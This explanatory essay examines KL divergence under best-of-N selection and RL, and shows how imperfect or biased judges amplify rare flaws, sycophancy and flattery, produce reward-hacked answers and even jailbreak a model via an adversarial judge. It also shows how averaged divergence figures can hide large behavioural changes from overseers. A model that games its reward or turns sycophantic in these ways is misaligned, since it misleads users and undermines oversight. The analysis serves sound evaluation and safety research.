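No policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-1000 could raise the average score much further. Mroueh proves that, for normal scores, the rise is at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. A policy that moved the whole bell curve up by m standard deviations without changing its shape would reach this limit, because its divergence would be m²/2 nats. At 5.91 nats the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, so best-of-1000 achieves 94% of the largest possible rise.

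The figure of 3.24 assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. If they were spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the average would rise by only 1.73 standard deviations, because the maximum itself is only about that far above the original average. If they followed an exponential distribution, in which very high scores are less rare than under a bell curve, the average would rise by 6.49. The KL divergence is 5.91 nats in all three cases. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed the ceiling for scores that follow a bell curve, but the ceiling can be higher if the reference policy's scores have a fatter upper tail.

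### Telling the two policies apart

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

The difference in probability is largest for the set of all answers that best-of-N makes more likely, meaning those whose probability ratio, N × u^(N−1), is above 1. For N = 1000, these are the answers with a rank above 0.9931. The reference policy produces one of them 0.7% of the time, and best-of-1000 does so 99.9% of the time. The difference is 0.992, which agrees with Mroueh's general expression for best-of-N.

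Suppose someone picks one of the two policies by coin toss, draws an answer from it and tells you only the answer's rank. The best strategy is to guess best-of-1000 if the rank is above 0.9931 and the reference policy otherwise, which would be right 99.6% of the time. Someone who read the answer without knowing its rank might have no idea which policy produced it.

Another measure, the chi-squared divergence, averages the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1 over answers from the reference policy. For best-of-N it equals (N−1)²/(2N−1), or about 499 for N = 1000. Adding 1 gives the average probability ratio of the answers that best-of-1000 returns, so those answers are, on average, about 500 times as probable as they were before selection.

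### Why the usual KL divergence is so small

KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, so making an answer ten times as probable adds only 2.3 nats to its log ratio. Best-of-1000 can make an answer at most 1000 times as probable, so no answer's log ratio can exceed log 1000, or 6.91 nats. A policy could make a rare behaviour a thousand times as common and still have a divergence below 7 nats.

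The usual direction also gives almost no weight to answers that the new policy almost never gives. An answer in the middle of the reference policy's ranking has a probability ratio of 1000 × 0.5^999, or about 10^−298, and the logarithm of that ratio is about −686. But the average is over answers from best-of-1000, which returns anything from the bottom 99% only about four times in 100,000, so these large negative logarithms barely affect the average.

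In the opposite direction, the average is over answers from the reference policy. The average of log u over these answers is −1, so

KL(reference ‖ best-of-N) = −log N − (N−1) × (−1) = N − 1 − log N

For N = 1000 this is the 992 nats mentioned earlier. Much of that figure depends on whether an answer that users will never see has become 10^30 or 10^300 times less probable. This makes no practical difference, so the figure isn't a better description of the change in behaviour.

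The table compares the measures at several values of N. The rise in score assumes a normal distribution.

| N | KL, new to reference (nats) | Win rate | Rise in average score (standard deviations) | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL, reference to new (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 1.42 | 0.65 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 0.92 | 31 | 59 |
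| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 0.992 | 499 | 992 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 4.28 | 0.9998 | 29,999 | 59,988 |

By 3 nats, the win rate and the total variation distance are already close to their maximum of 1. A limit of 6 or 8 nats therefore allows a policy whose answers hardly overlap with the reference policy's usual ones.

### A judge with a weakness

All these measures describe how the judge's rankings change. To see what that could mean for users, suppose that the judge has a weakness and scores every answer with a certain flaw above every answer without it. Best-of-N then returns a flawed answer unless all N draws are free of the flaw. If a share p of the reference policy's answers have the flaw, this happens with probability

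1 − (1−p)^N

For small p, this is close to 1 − e^(−Np). Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give the same expression for the chance that N attempts at a problem include at least one correct answer. The same calculation therefore describes both why repeated sampling helps with hard problems and how it finds flaws.

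| Flawed share of the reference's answers | After best-of-8 (1.20 nats) | After best-of-64 (3.17 nats) | After best-of-1000 (5.91 nats) | After best-of-60,000 (10.0 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 99.996% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| one in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

Suppose the scorer always prefers answers with a certain flaw, and a fraction p of the original model's answers have it. Best-of-N makes the flaw about N times as common as long as it stays rare, and puts it in nearly every answer once N is well above 1/p. At N = 1000, a flaw that was in one answer in a hundred ends up in practically all of them. A flaw that was in one answer in a million rises only to one in a thousand, though another policy with the same KL divergence might make it more common.

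The flaw in the 0.1% row would be hard to find in testing. A tester who read 100 ordinary answers would have a 90% chance of never seeing it, yet most of the answers best-of-1000 returned would have it.

The same arithmetic applies when someone deliberately chooses a bad judge. Beirami and colleagues suggest that a guarantee of small divergence could help a company's risk managers keep a model close to a safe reference. They also warn that best-of-N with an adversarial judge can jailbreak a model, getting it to give answers it normally refuses. If the judge favoured compliant answers, best-of-1000 would raise the success rate from one in a thousand to the 63% in the table.

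Judges are seldom so consistent, but a milder preference can also have a large effect. Suppose that 10% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and that the judge's scores are normally distributed, with flattering answers averaging one standard deviation higher than plain ones. Many plain answers would still outscore many flattering ones, but about 70% of best-of-1000 winners would be flattering.

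Yano and colleagues show that a judge can score correct answers higher on average and still select wrong ones, if the scores of wrong answers are more widely spread. Suppose that correct answers average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The best of eight correct answers then averages 2.42 points, and the best of eight wrong ones averages 2.14. With a thousand of each, the best correct answer averages 4.24 and the best wrong one 4.86. A test that compared answers in pairs would find this judge usually right, but it would rarely examine the few top-scoring answers that strong selection depends on.

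### Honesty, flattery or commas

Suppose we run best-of-1000 on one model with three different judges. The first rewards honesty, the second rewards flattery, and the third counts commas and breaks ties alphabetically. Because the formula depends only on N, the KL divergence is 5.91 nats for all three. Each resulting policy also beats the reference policy 99.9% of the time on its own judge's score.

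The third judge is less far-fetched than it sounds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that some reward models give higher scores for redundant whitespace or invented supporting details, and others for overconfidence or agreement with the user.

Replacing KL with total variation or chi-squared wouldn't show which judge did the selecting. In Mroueh's proof, each measure is an average of some function of N × u^(N−1), and N is the only number in that expression that anyone chooses.

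The three policies could still be very different. If honesty and flattery were unrelated in the model's answers, only one answer in a million would be in the top thousandth for both. Answers that the honesty judge scored highest would mostly get ordinary scores from the flattery judge, and vice versa. The honesty and flattery policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, but they would favour different answers.

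In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat a KL budget as a limit on how far further training may move a model, and then ask which direction the model should move. They trained two Qwen3 models on questions paired with final answers, without any reasoning. Updating all of a model's weights often improved the target task but damaged its reasoning and general abilities. Updating only certain layers, with the same kind of data, improved the target task and preserved both. Their theory applies to small changes and uses KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, so it doesn't carry over directly to best-of-1000. But their experiments show that the direction of change matters in trained models too.

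### Traits that need not change

A KL divergence of six nats doesn't prove that anything a user cares about has changed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact expression for how much any trait of the answers changes under best-of-N:

change in the trait's average = N × Cov(trait, rank^(N−1))

Cov is the covariance over answers from the reference policy. It is positive if the trait tends to be stronger where rank^(N−1) is higher, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. The formula follows because the trait's new average is its old average with each answer weighted by its probability ratio, N × rank^(N−1). These weights average 1, so subtracting the old average leaves the covariance of the trait with the weight.

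For N = 1000, the selected answer almost always comes from the top 1% of the model's answers by score, so a trait's share after selection is close to its share in that top 1%. If 30% of the model's answers use British spelling, and the share is the same at every rank, it will still be 30% after selection. If British spelling is more common in the top 1%, its share will rise, even if it is no more common among high-scoring answers in general.

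Shapira and colleagues apply their result to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Selection makes a model more sycophantic if agreement is overrepresented among the answers the judge scores highest. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the gap between the two scores predicted whether the model became more or less sycophantic.

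If a trait and the judge's score are jointly normal with correlation r, best-of-1000 raises the trait's average by 3.24 × r standard deviations. A correlation of 0.5 gives a rise of 1.62 standard deviations, and 0.1 gives 0.32. If the correlation is −0.2, the average falls by 0.65. If it is zero, the average stays the same, although the KL divergence is still 5.91 nats.

With the checksum judge from earlier, users would see no difference. Six nats is enough to change honesty or flattery drastically, but we have to measure those traits to find out whether they did change.

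Gui and colleagues measured answer length in dialogue and summarization, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model as the judge. On dialogue, best-of-8 won most comparisons with the reference policy but barely changed the average length. Some models trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had similar win rates, but their answers were nearly twice as long. The estimated KL divergences didn't reflect these differences in length. Gui and colleagues therefore doubt that controlling KL divergence reliably preserves the traits that developers don't want to change.

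## Why does the change look even smaller when it is measured per token?

Dividing an answer's KL divergence by its number of tokens can make a drastic change look negligible. If best-of-1000 returns a 500-token answer, its divergence of 5.91 nats averages 0.012 nats per token. The average also doesn't show where the change is. A policy that slightly alters every word can have the same per-token KL as one that makes a single decision the reference would almost never make, such as inventing a source.

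### The chain rule

Because token probabilities multiply, the logarithm of an answer's probability ratio is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' ratios. Taking the average over answers from the new policy gives the chain rule:

KL(whole answer) = expected sum, over all tokens, of KL(next token, given the text so far)

Suppose the new policy opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and the reference policy 50% of the time. This choice adds 0.37 nats, the same as the biased coin earlier. After "Yes" the two policies continue identically, but after "No" their continuations differ by 2 nats. The new policy opens with "No" only 10% of the time, so the total divergence is 0.37 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.57 nats.

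An early token can increase the divergence at later tokens by leading to text on which the policies disagree. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that common training code penalizes each token's divergence separately, without accounting for this effect. Such a penalty only partly controls the divergence of the whole answer.

The chain rule also shows how 0.012 nats per token adds up over a whole answer. On average, each token multiplies the odds that the answer came from best-of-1000 by only about 1.012, but 500 tokens together multiply them by about 370.

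A limit on per-token KL allows a larger total KL for longer answers. A limit of 5.91 nats per 500 tokens allows 23.6 nats over 2000 tokens, which is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference would do only once in about 18 billion answers. A policy could also lower its per-token KL by padding its answers with text that the reference would have written anyway.

The per-token average is still useful in training, even if it isn't necessarily a good measure of how much the policy has changed. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on training a model to stay close to a teacher, notes that a penalty on the total divergence grows with length and can favour short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that bias and makes it easier to find a β that works for different datasets.

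When answers vary in length, the per-token figure also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose half of the prompts get 20-token refusals with a divergence of 6 nats, and the other half get 980-token answers with zero divergence. The average total is 3 nats per answer. Dividing the total divergence by the total number of tokens gives 0.006 nats per token, but averaging the per-token divergence of each answer gives 0.15, 25 times as much.

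### A slight shift everywhere, or one decision

A reference policy might choose between two equally likely synonyms 500 times in each answer. If a new policy picks the first synonym 57.7% of the time instead of 50%, each choice adds about 0.012 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 5.91. An answer would use the first synonym about 288 times instead of 250, which a statistician could detect but most readers wouldn't notice.

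The second new policy always makes one early decision that the reference makes in only one answer in 369, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, refusing a harmless request or citing a source that doesn't exist. It then continues exactly as the reference would from there. The decision adds log 369, or 5.91 nats, to the divergence, and the other 499 tokens add nothing. Both new policies have the same total divergence and the same per-token average, but only the second would be worrying.

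For best-of-N, the formula gives the total divergence, and the judge determines which tokens contribute to it. In the earlier example, the judge always prefers answers with a certain flaw, which appears in one reference answer in a thousand. If the first token determines whether the flaw appears, then with N = 1000 that token alone adds 3.71 nats, the same as for the pass/fail judge. The other 499 tokens add the remaining 2.20 nats, or 0.004 each on average.

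Real models can also differ mainly in their opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with versions of each trained to refuse harmful requests. The KL divergence between each pair was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The trained Llama began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the harmful requests in their test.

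Qi and colleagues then made the untrained Llama start its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Changing the opening was therefore enough to change most of the answers, even though the original model wrote the rest. Their per-token divergences don't add up to the KL divergence of whole answers, because they measured them along harmful answers that another model had written, and the chain rule requires text from the new policy.

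A model doesn't have to decide how to respond in its first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes one that assesses the request first. The model's divergence from a version without the safety training peaked near the token that stated the decision, then gradually disappeared.

### Which tokens change in trained models

The most detailed recent study of this kind is *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct. The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained on mathematics, one with a method called DAPO and one from a project called SimpleRL. They took answers from each trained version and compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's at every position.

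The two models' probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty can't be the reason so few positions changed. The differences were largest on average near the start of an answer and rose slightly again near the end, though individual answers had large differences throughout. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in smaller Qwen models and in Mistral-Small-24B. Training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate example answers changed many more positions.

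They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds 0.69 nats. It can identify which positions changed, but its values don't add up to the KL divergence of the whole answer.

To find out whether those positions mattered, the researchers swapped tokens between the models. The original model generated an answer, except that the trained model chose the next token wherever their probabilities differed by more than a threshold. They also did the reverse, letting the original model choose a few tokens in the trained model's answers. They used the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The counts below are averages per answer and exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

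| Trained version and test | Trained model's tokens put into the original's answers | Accuracy | Original's tokens put into the trained model's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
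| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Swapping enough tokens would eventually turn one model into the other, so the interesting result is how few were needed. With SimpleRL, swapping 13 to 38 tokens per answer was enough to gain everything the training had achieved, and swapping about 30 was enough to lose it. An average over all tokens would consist mostly of positions that training had not changed.

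Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, counted the positions at which training had changed the model's preferred token. In four pairs of original and trained Qwen models, it had changed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. Replacing the original model's token with the trained model's at all of those positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was inevitable because both models always chose their preferred token, so the replacements recreated the trained model's answers word for word. A more informative result is that random replacements gave no improvement over the original model.

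In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between a small Qwen model and a larger one that served as its teacher. The top 20% of 5.24 million token positions accounted for 94% of the total divergence, so a position in that group had, on average, about 60 times the divergence of one outside it. The two are separate models, so these figures may not hold for a model and its own trained version.

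Their experiments also suggest that a large divergence is a reason to examine a token, though it doesn't prove that the token matters. The small model solved 28% of a set of mathematics problems on its own. Letting the teacher replace about two dozen tokens per answer raised that score by 18 percentage points more at positions with high KL divergence than at random positions. But even with several measures combined, the researchers could barely predict whether any single replacement would help.

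An important change can also consist of several choices that each look ordinary. Meng and colleagues found that, where the trained and original models differed most, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original's top three. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 30%, always choosing it adds only 1.2 nats. Five such choices add 6.0 nats, and the reference model would make all five in only about one answer in 400.

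### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over prompts hides changes in the same way. Suppose a model behaves exactly like the reference on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, it always does something the reference does once in a thousand answers. The divergence is log 1000, or 6.91 nats, on each affected prompt and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.07 nats per answer. With 500-token answers, that is 0.00014 nats per token.

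The affected prompts might be the ones that matter most, such as questions about medication or requests to check a contract. A random sample of 100 prompts would include none of them 37% of the time, and the measured divergence would then be zero.

Under the formula's assumptions, best-of-N has the same divergence on every prompt. A trained policy that averages 5.91 nats could diverge by that much on every prompt, or by almost nothing on most prompts and a huge amount on a few. If a policy averaged 8 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues used, and all of its divergence was on 1% of prompts, it could diverge by 800 nats on each of them. That would be enough for it to always give one specific answer of about 500 tokens, even if the reference gave each token only a 20% chance.

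*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small total divergence doesn't guarantee a small maximum token divergence. In its example, two policies differ by 1 nat after one particular piece of text and are otherwise identical. If that text comes up with probability p, the total divergence is p nats. As p shrinks, the total approaches zero, but the largest token divergence stays at 1 nat.

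They were studying small mismatches between the copy of a model that writes answers and the copy that learns from them. To keep training stable, they discarded answers on which the copies diverged too much. Loose limits on the largest and the average token divergence each failed alone but worked together. A stricter version of either limit worked alone. The proof applies to any pair of policies, but the experiment doesn't show which limits would stop a policy from exploiting a flawed judge.

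### What a useful report of KL would contain

A useful report would start with the total KL divergence per answer, which the AI researcher Michael Cohen and colleagues also recommend over the per-token figure. It would then give the average answer length, so that readers can calculate the pooled per-token average, followed by the largest divergences at individual tokens and the spread across prompts.

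The table compares the three imaginary policies from this section, with 500-token answers.

| Policy | Average per token (nats) | Average total per answer (nats) | Largest token divergence (nats) | Total on the most affected 1% of prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight shift in every word | 0.012 | 5.91 | 0.012 | 5.91 |
| One early decision on every prompt | 0.012 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| One early decision on 1% of prompts | 0.00014 | 0.07 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

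The largest token divergence separates the first two policies, and the spread across prompts identifies the third. The total is still necessary because a policy could make five ordinary-looking choices that each add 1.2 nats, with no single large value.

Most of this is easy to measure for a trained model. A researcher who has both models' probabilities for every possible next token can calculate the divergence at each position exactly, and needs to sample only the answers. The largest divergence depends heavily on how many answers the researcher samples, so it helps to report percentiles too. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) reports them for a model learning from a teacher. Three quarters of tokens had divergences below roughly 0.03 to 0.10 nats, and the top 5% were above roughly 0.2 to 0.5 nats.

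Reporting divergence separately for different kinds of prompts would also help. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with the original model on safety prompts and on general prompts. The divergence was high throughout the answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones, as its developers intended. A single average over both sets would have hidden this difference and would have depended on how many prompts of each kind the test included.

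As with best-of-N, these figures don't measure whether a change was an improvement, but researchers can use the largest values to decide which answers to read first.

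## What happened when researchers selected hard against an imperfect judge?

The outcome depended mostly on the judge. In experiments at roughly 5 to 10 nats, strong selection sometimes gave answers worse than a single ordinary draw, and sometimes more than doubled the share of correct ones. Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises and then falls, a pattern many researchers now expect. In later experiments, true reward followed the same pattern with some judges and rose steadily with others.

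### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people to measure how selection affects true quality, so they used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The researchers used it to score pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. These smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were the judges. Best-of-N picked answers by a small model's score, and the researchers then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

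The gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in true reward over the reference policy. The constant α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The curve is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence because KL divergence is the square of d. A curve that peaked at 2 nats, or N = 19, would return to zero at 8 nats, or about N = 8100, and selecting any harder would be worse than taking the first answer.

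β was smaller for larger judges. True reward therefore peaked at a lower KL divergence with a small judge than with a large one, and the peak itself was lower.

Gao and colleagues chose this curve from their results up to N = 1000, and it predicted the later run at N = 60,000 well. The extrapolation was shorter than the jump in N suggests, because the curve is a function of d, which is only 30% larger at N = 60,000 than at N = 1000.

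The amount of training data mattered too. Judges trained on fewer than about 2000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and selecting with them achieved little. More data raised true reward and reduced overoptimization. A 2026 law by Aouad and colleagues relates the KL budget to the amount of preference data. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were already better before selection, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

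### A riddle about holes

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answers best-of-N selected as N grew, using a judge with 12 million parameters.

| N | Selected answer | Judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
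| 100 to 1000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the usual answer, but best-of-30 replaced it with a worse one that the judge scored higher. The gold score doesn't simply rise and then fall in this example, because the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

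The formula may overestimate the divergence for a prompt like this one, because a model might write "A sponge" many times in 1000 draws. If the judge ranked that answer near the top, the true divergence would be well below 5.9 nats.

### More KL for the same gain

Gao and colleagues also trained policies against the same judges with reinforcement learning. Both the rise and the fall in true reward took far more KL divergence than with best-of-N. They attribute this to best-of-N searching close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

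When the researchers plotted true reward against the judge's score instead of KL divergence, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This is part of why they advised against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without changing the true reward or the judge's score. Conversely, they warned, as mentioned at the start, that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

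The KL penalty did little to help in these experiments. It made the policy settle at a smaller divergence from the reference, much as stopping training early would have. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty got higher scores from the judge than policies trained without it, but their true reward was the same, so the gap between score and true reward was wider. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

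### Four judges at N = 8192

The gold model was a stand-in for quality. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) instead used questions with known answers from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (much harder problems), and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam). They drew about 20,000 answers to each question from several small open models and simulated best-of-N by picking from random subsets. They used four publicly available reward models as judges. The largest N was 8192, or 8.0 nats by the formula.

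The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single ordinary answer, so +100% means twice as many correct answers.

| Policy and test | OASST judge (1.4 billion parameters) | GEMMA-RM judge (2 billion) | LLAMA-RM judge (3 billion) | ARMO-RM judge (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
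| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3% | +15% | +42% | +22% |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |

Only the judge differs within each row, so the formula gives the same KL divergence across the row. For Mistral-7B on MATH, changing the judge turned a loss of one fifth into a more than twofold gain.

Huang and colleagues report 11 combinations of policy and test. Selecting with any of the three larger judges raised accuracy in all 11. Selecting with OASST lowered it in nine, though several of those drops are within the margin of error. LLAMA-RM beat the largest judge, ARMO-RM, on MATH with every policy they tried.

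Even where N = 8192 improved accuracy, a smaller N might have improved it more. In some cases, though, accuracy kept rising over the whole range of N. To find out why, the researchers plotted the judges' scores for right and wrong answers to one GSM8K question. ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a right answer. With such a judge, increasing N only makes best-of-N more likely to return a right answer.

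They also tried a gentler selection method that limits the chi-squared divergence from the reference. With OASST as the judge, Mistral-7B's result on MATH went from 20% below the single-answer accuracy to 10% above it, so the samples had contained good answers that the earlier selection missed. With ARMO-RM, a better judge, the gain shrank from 102% to 91%, even though the researchers had picked the best setting for each case.

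### Accuracy that fell by N = 512

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, looked more closely at OASST. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At 512 answers, the formula gives a divergence of 5.2 nats. As the number of answers grew, the accuracy of plain best-of-N rose and then fell on all three of their tests: GSM8K, a 500-question version of MATH, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

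The researchers suspected that the judge was most wrong about unusual answers, so they trained a small network to detect them. The network learned to reproduce the judge's internal representation of ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions. Its error is small for answers like those it has seen and large for others, so the error measures how unusual an answer is. They subtracted this error from the judge's score before choosing the winner. They also tried ignoring the judge's score and choosing the least unusual answer.

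| Test | Judge alone, best N | Judge alone, N = 512 | Judge minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, selection at N = 512 did better without the judge's scores than with them. All of these methods choose from the same 512 answers, so the formula gives each a divergence of 5.2 nats, but their accuracy on BigBench-Hard ranged from 1.7% to 22.1%.

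The fall to 1.7% probably isn't all due to bad reasoning, since many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few choices and guessing would score higher. Some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that didn't follow the required format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. One long answer halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400, arrived at 50, and left out the required line with the final number. The judge ranked this answer first out of 1000. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. On another question, the judge ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th, and the penalty raised it to first.

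### No fall by N = 256

Wang and colleagues found no such decline in true reward up to N = 256, a divergence of at most about 4.5 nats. They used three policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and built their judges on the same three base models. The true reward was the average score of two much larger reward models.

True reward rose more slowly than the judge's score. Wang and colleagues put both on a common scale and measured the share of the judge's increase that true reward didn't match. At N = 64, or about 3.2 nats, this share averaged 42% for judges trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000, so more than half of the apparent improvement was real even with the least-trained judges.

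The judge's model family made much less difference. Judges built on the same base model as the policy scored its answers about 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other judges did, but this bonus existed before selection and barely changed as N grew. The share of the gain that wasn't real differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and other judges.

These judges may have held up better than OASST for at least two reasons. The experiment stopped at a smaller N, and a decline might have appeared at a larger one. Wang and colleagues had also trained their judges on answers from the same policies they later sampled, so the answers being scored were less likely to differ from the training data. Such training doesn't guarantee that a judge will hold up, though, because Gao and colleagues also trained their judges on a policy's own answers and still saw true reward fall.

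### Noise and bad favourites

A judge's score can exceed the true reward simply because the judge is noisy. If it adds random errors to the true reward, the top-scoring answers will tend to be ones with lucky errors. Gao and colleagues work out what happens when the true reward and the errors are independent and both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of judge's score then brings

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

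points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. This share doesn't change as selection gets stricter, so noise of this kind makes selection less useful but never harmful. The results of Wang and colleagues look like this case. The falls in the other experiments need a different explanation, and Gao and colleagues thought the likeliest one was that strong selection finds unusual answers for which the judge's score no longer tracks quality.

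In a made-up example, two judges rank a model's answers. For both judges, 40% of the answers in the bottom half are correct, and 80% of those in the top half are. The only exception is the second judge's top 1%, where just 20% are correct because that judge overrates a certain kind of wrong answer.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Correct answers, sound judge | Correct answers, judge with a bad top 1% |
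|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 59% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 80% | 75% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 80% | 52% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 80% | 20% |

The usual test of a judge is to show it a right and a wrong answer and see which one it scores higher. If order within each group is random, the sound judge would pass 71% of the time and the other judge 70%. A developer could easily miss this difference, although best-of-1000 is right four times out of five with the sound judge and one time in five with the other.

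Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how much best-of-N can magnify a judge's errors. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as probable as before, so the judge's average squared error can grow at most N-fold. Its typical error can then grow by a factor of at most √N, which is about 32 for N = 1000. A judge that is typically off by 0.01 on ordinary answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be off by 0.32 on the answers that best-of-1000 returns. They also construct cases in which the loss of true reward grows at about this rate. The best N balances this risk against the chance of missing good answers, so it depends on the judge's accuracy, which developers rarely know for a particular prompt.

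This is a worst case, and the results for the four judges above show that it needn't happen. Huang and colleagues note that their theory may be too pessimistic for a judge like ARMO-RM. An error does harm only if it puts a bad answer above the good ones, and a judge can be quite wrong about an answer's exact quality without misranking it in this way.

The clearest statement of when harm begins comes from robotics. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied robots that compare many possible movements with a learned score. Their planner weights each plan by e^(score/λ), the same form as the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, with λ in the place of β. They show that as 1/λ increases and the search gets harder,

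rate of change of true reward = Cov(true reward, judge's score)

The covariance is weighted towards the plans the planner currently favours. True reward therefore rises while the judge ranks those plans in roughly the right order, and falls once it ranks them in the wrong order. How well the judge ranks ordinary plans matters only at the start.

Their experiments show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons can be misleading. Harder search cut the true reward by up to 76%, while the judges still agreed with 75% to 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing which was better, and chose correctly in nearly 98% of the pairs that weren't too close to call. With a judge trained on these labels, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but hard search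 failed in all 20. The planner's starting policy opened it every time without any search.

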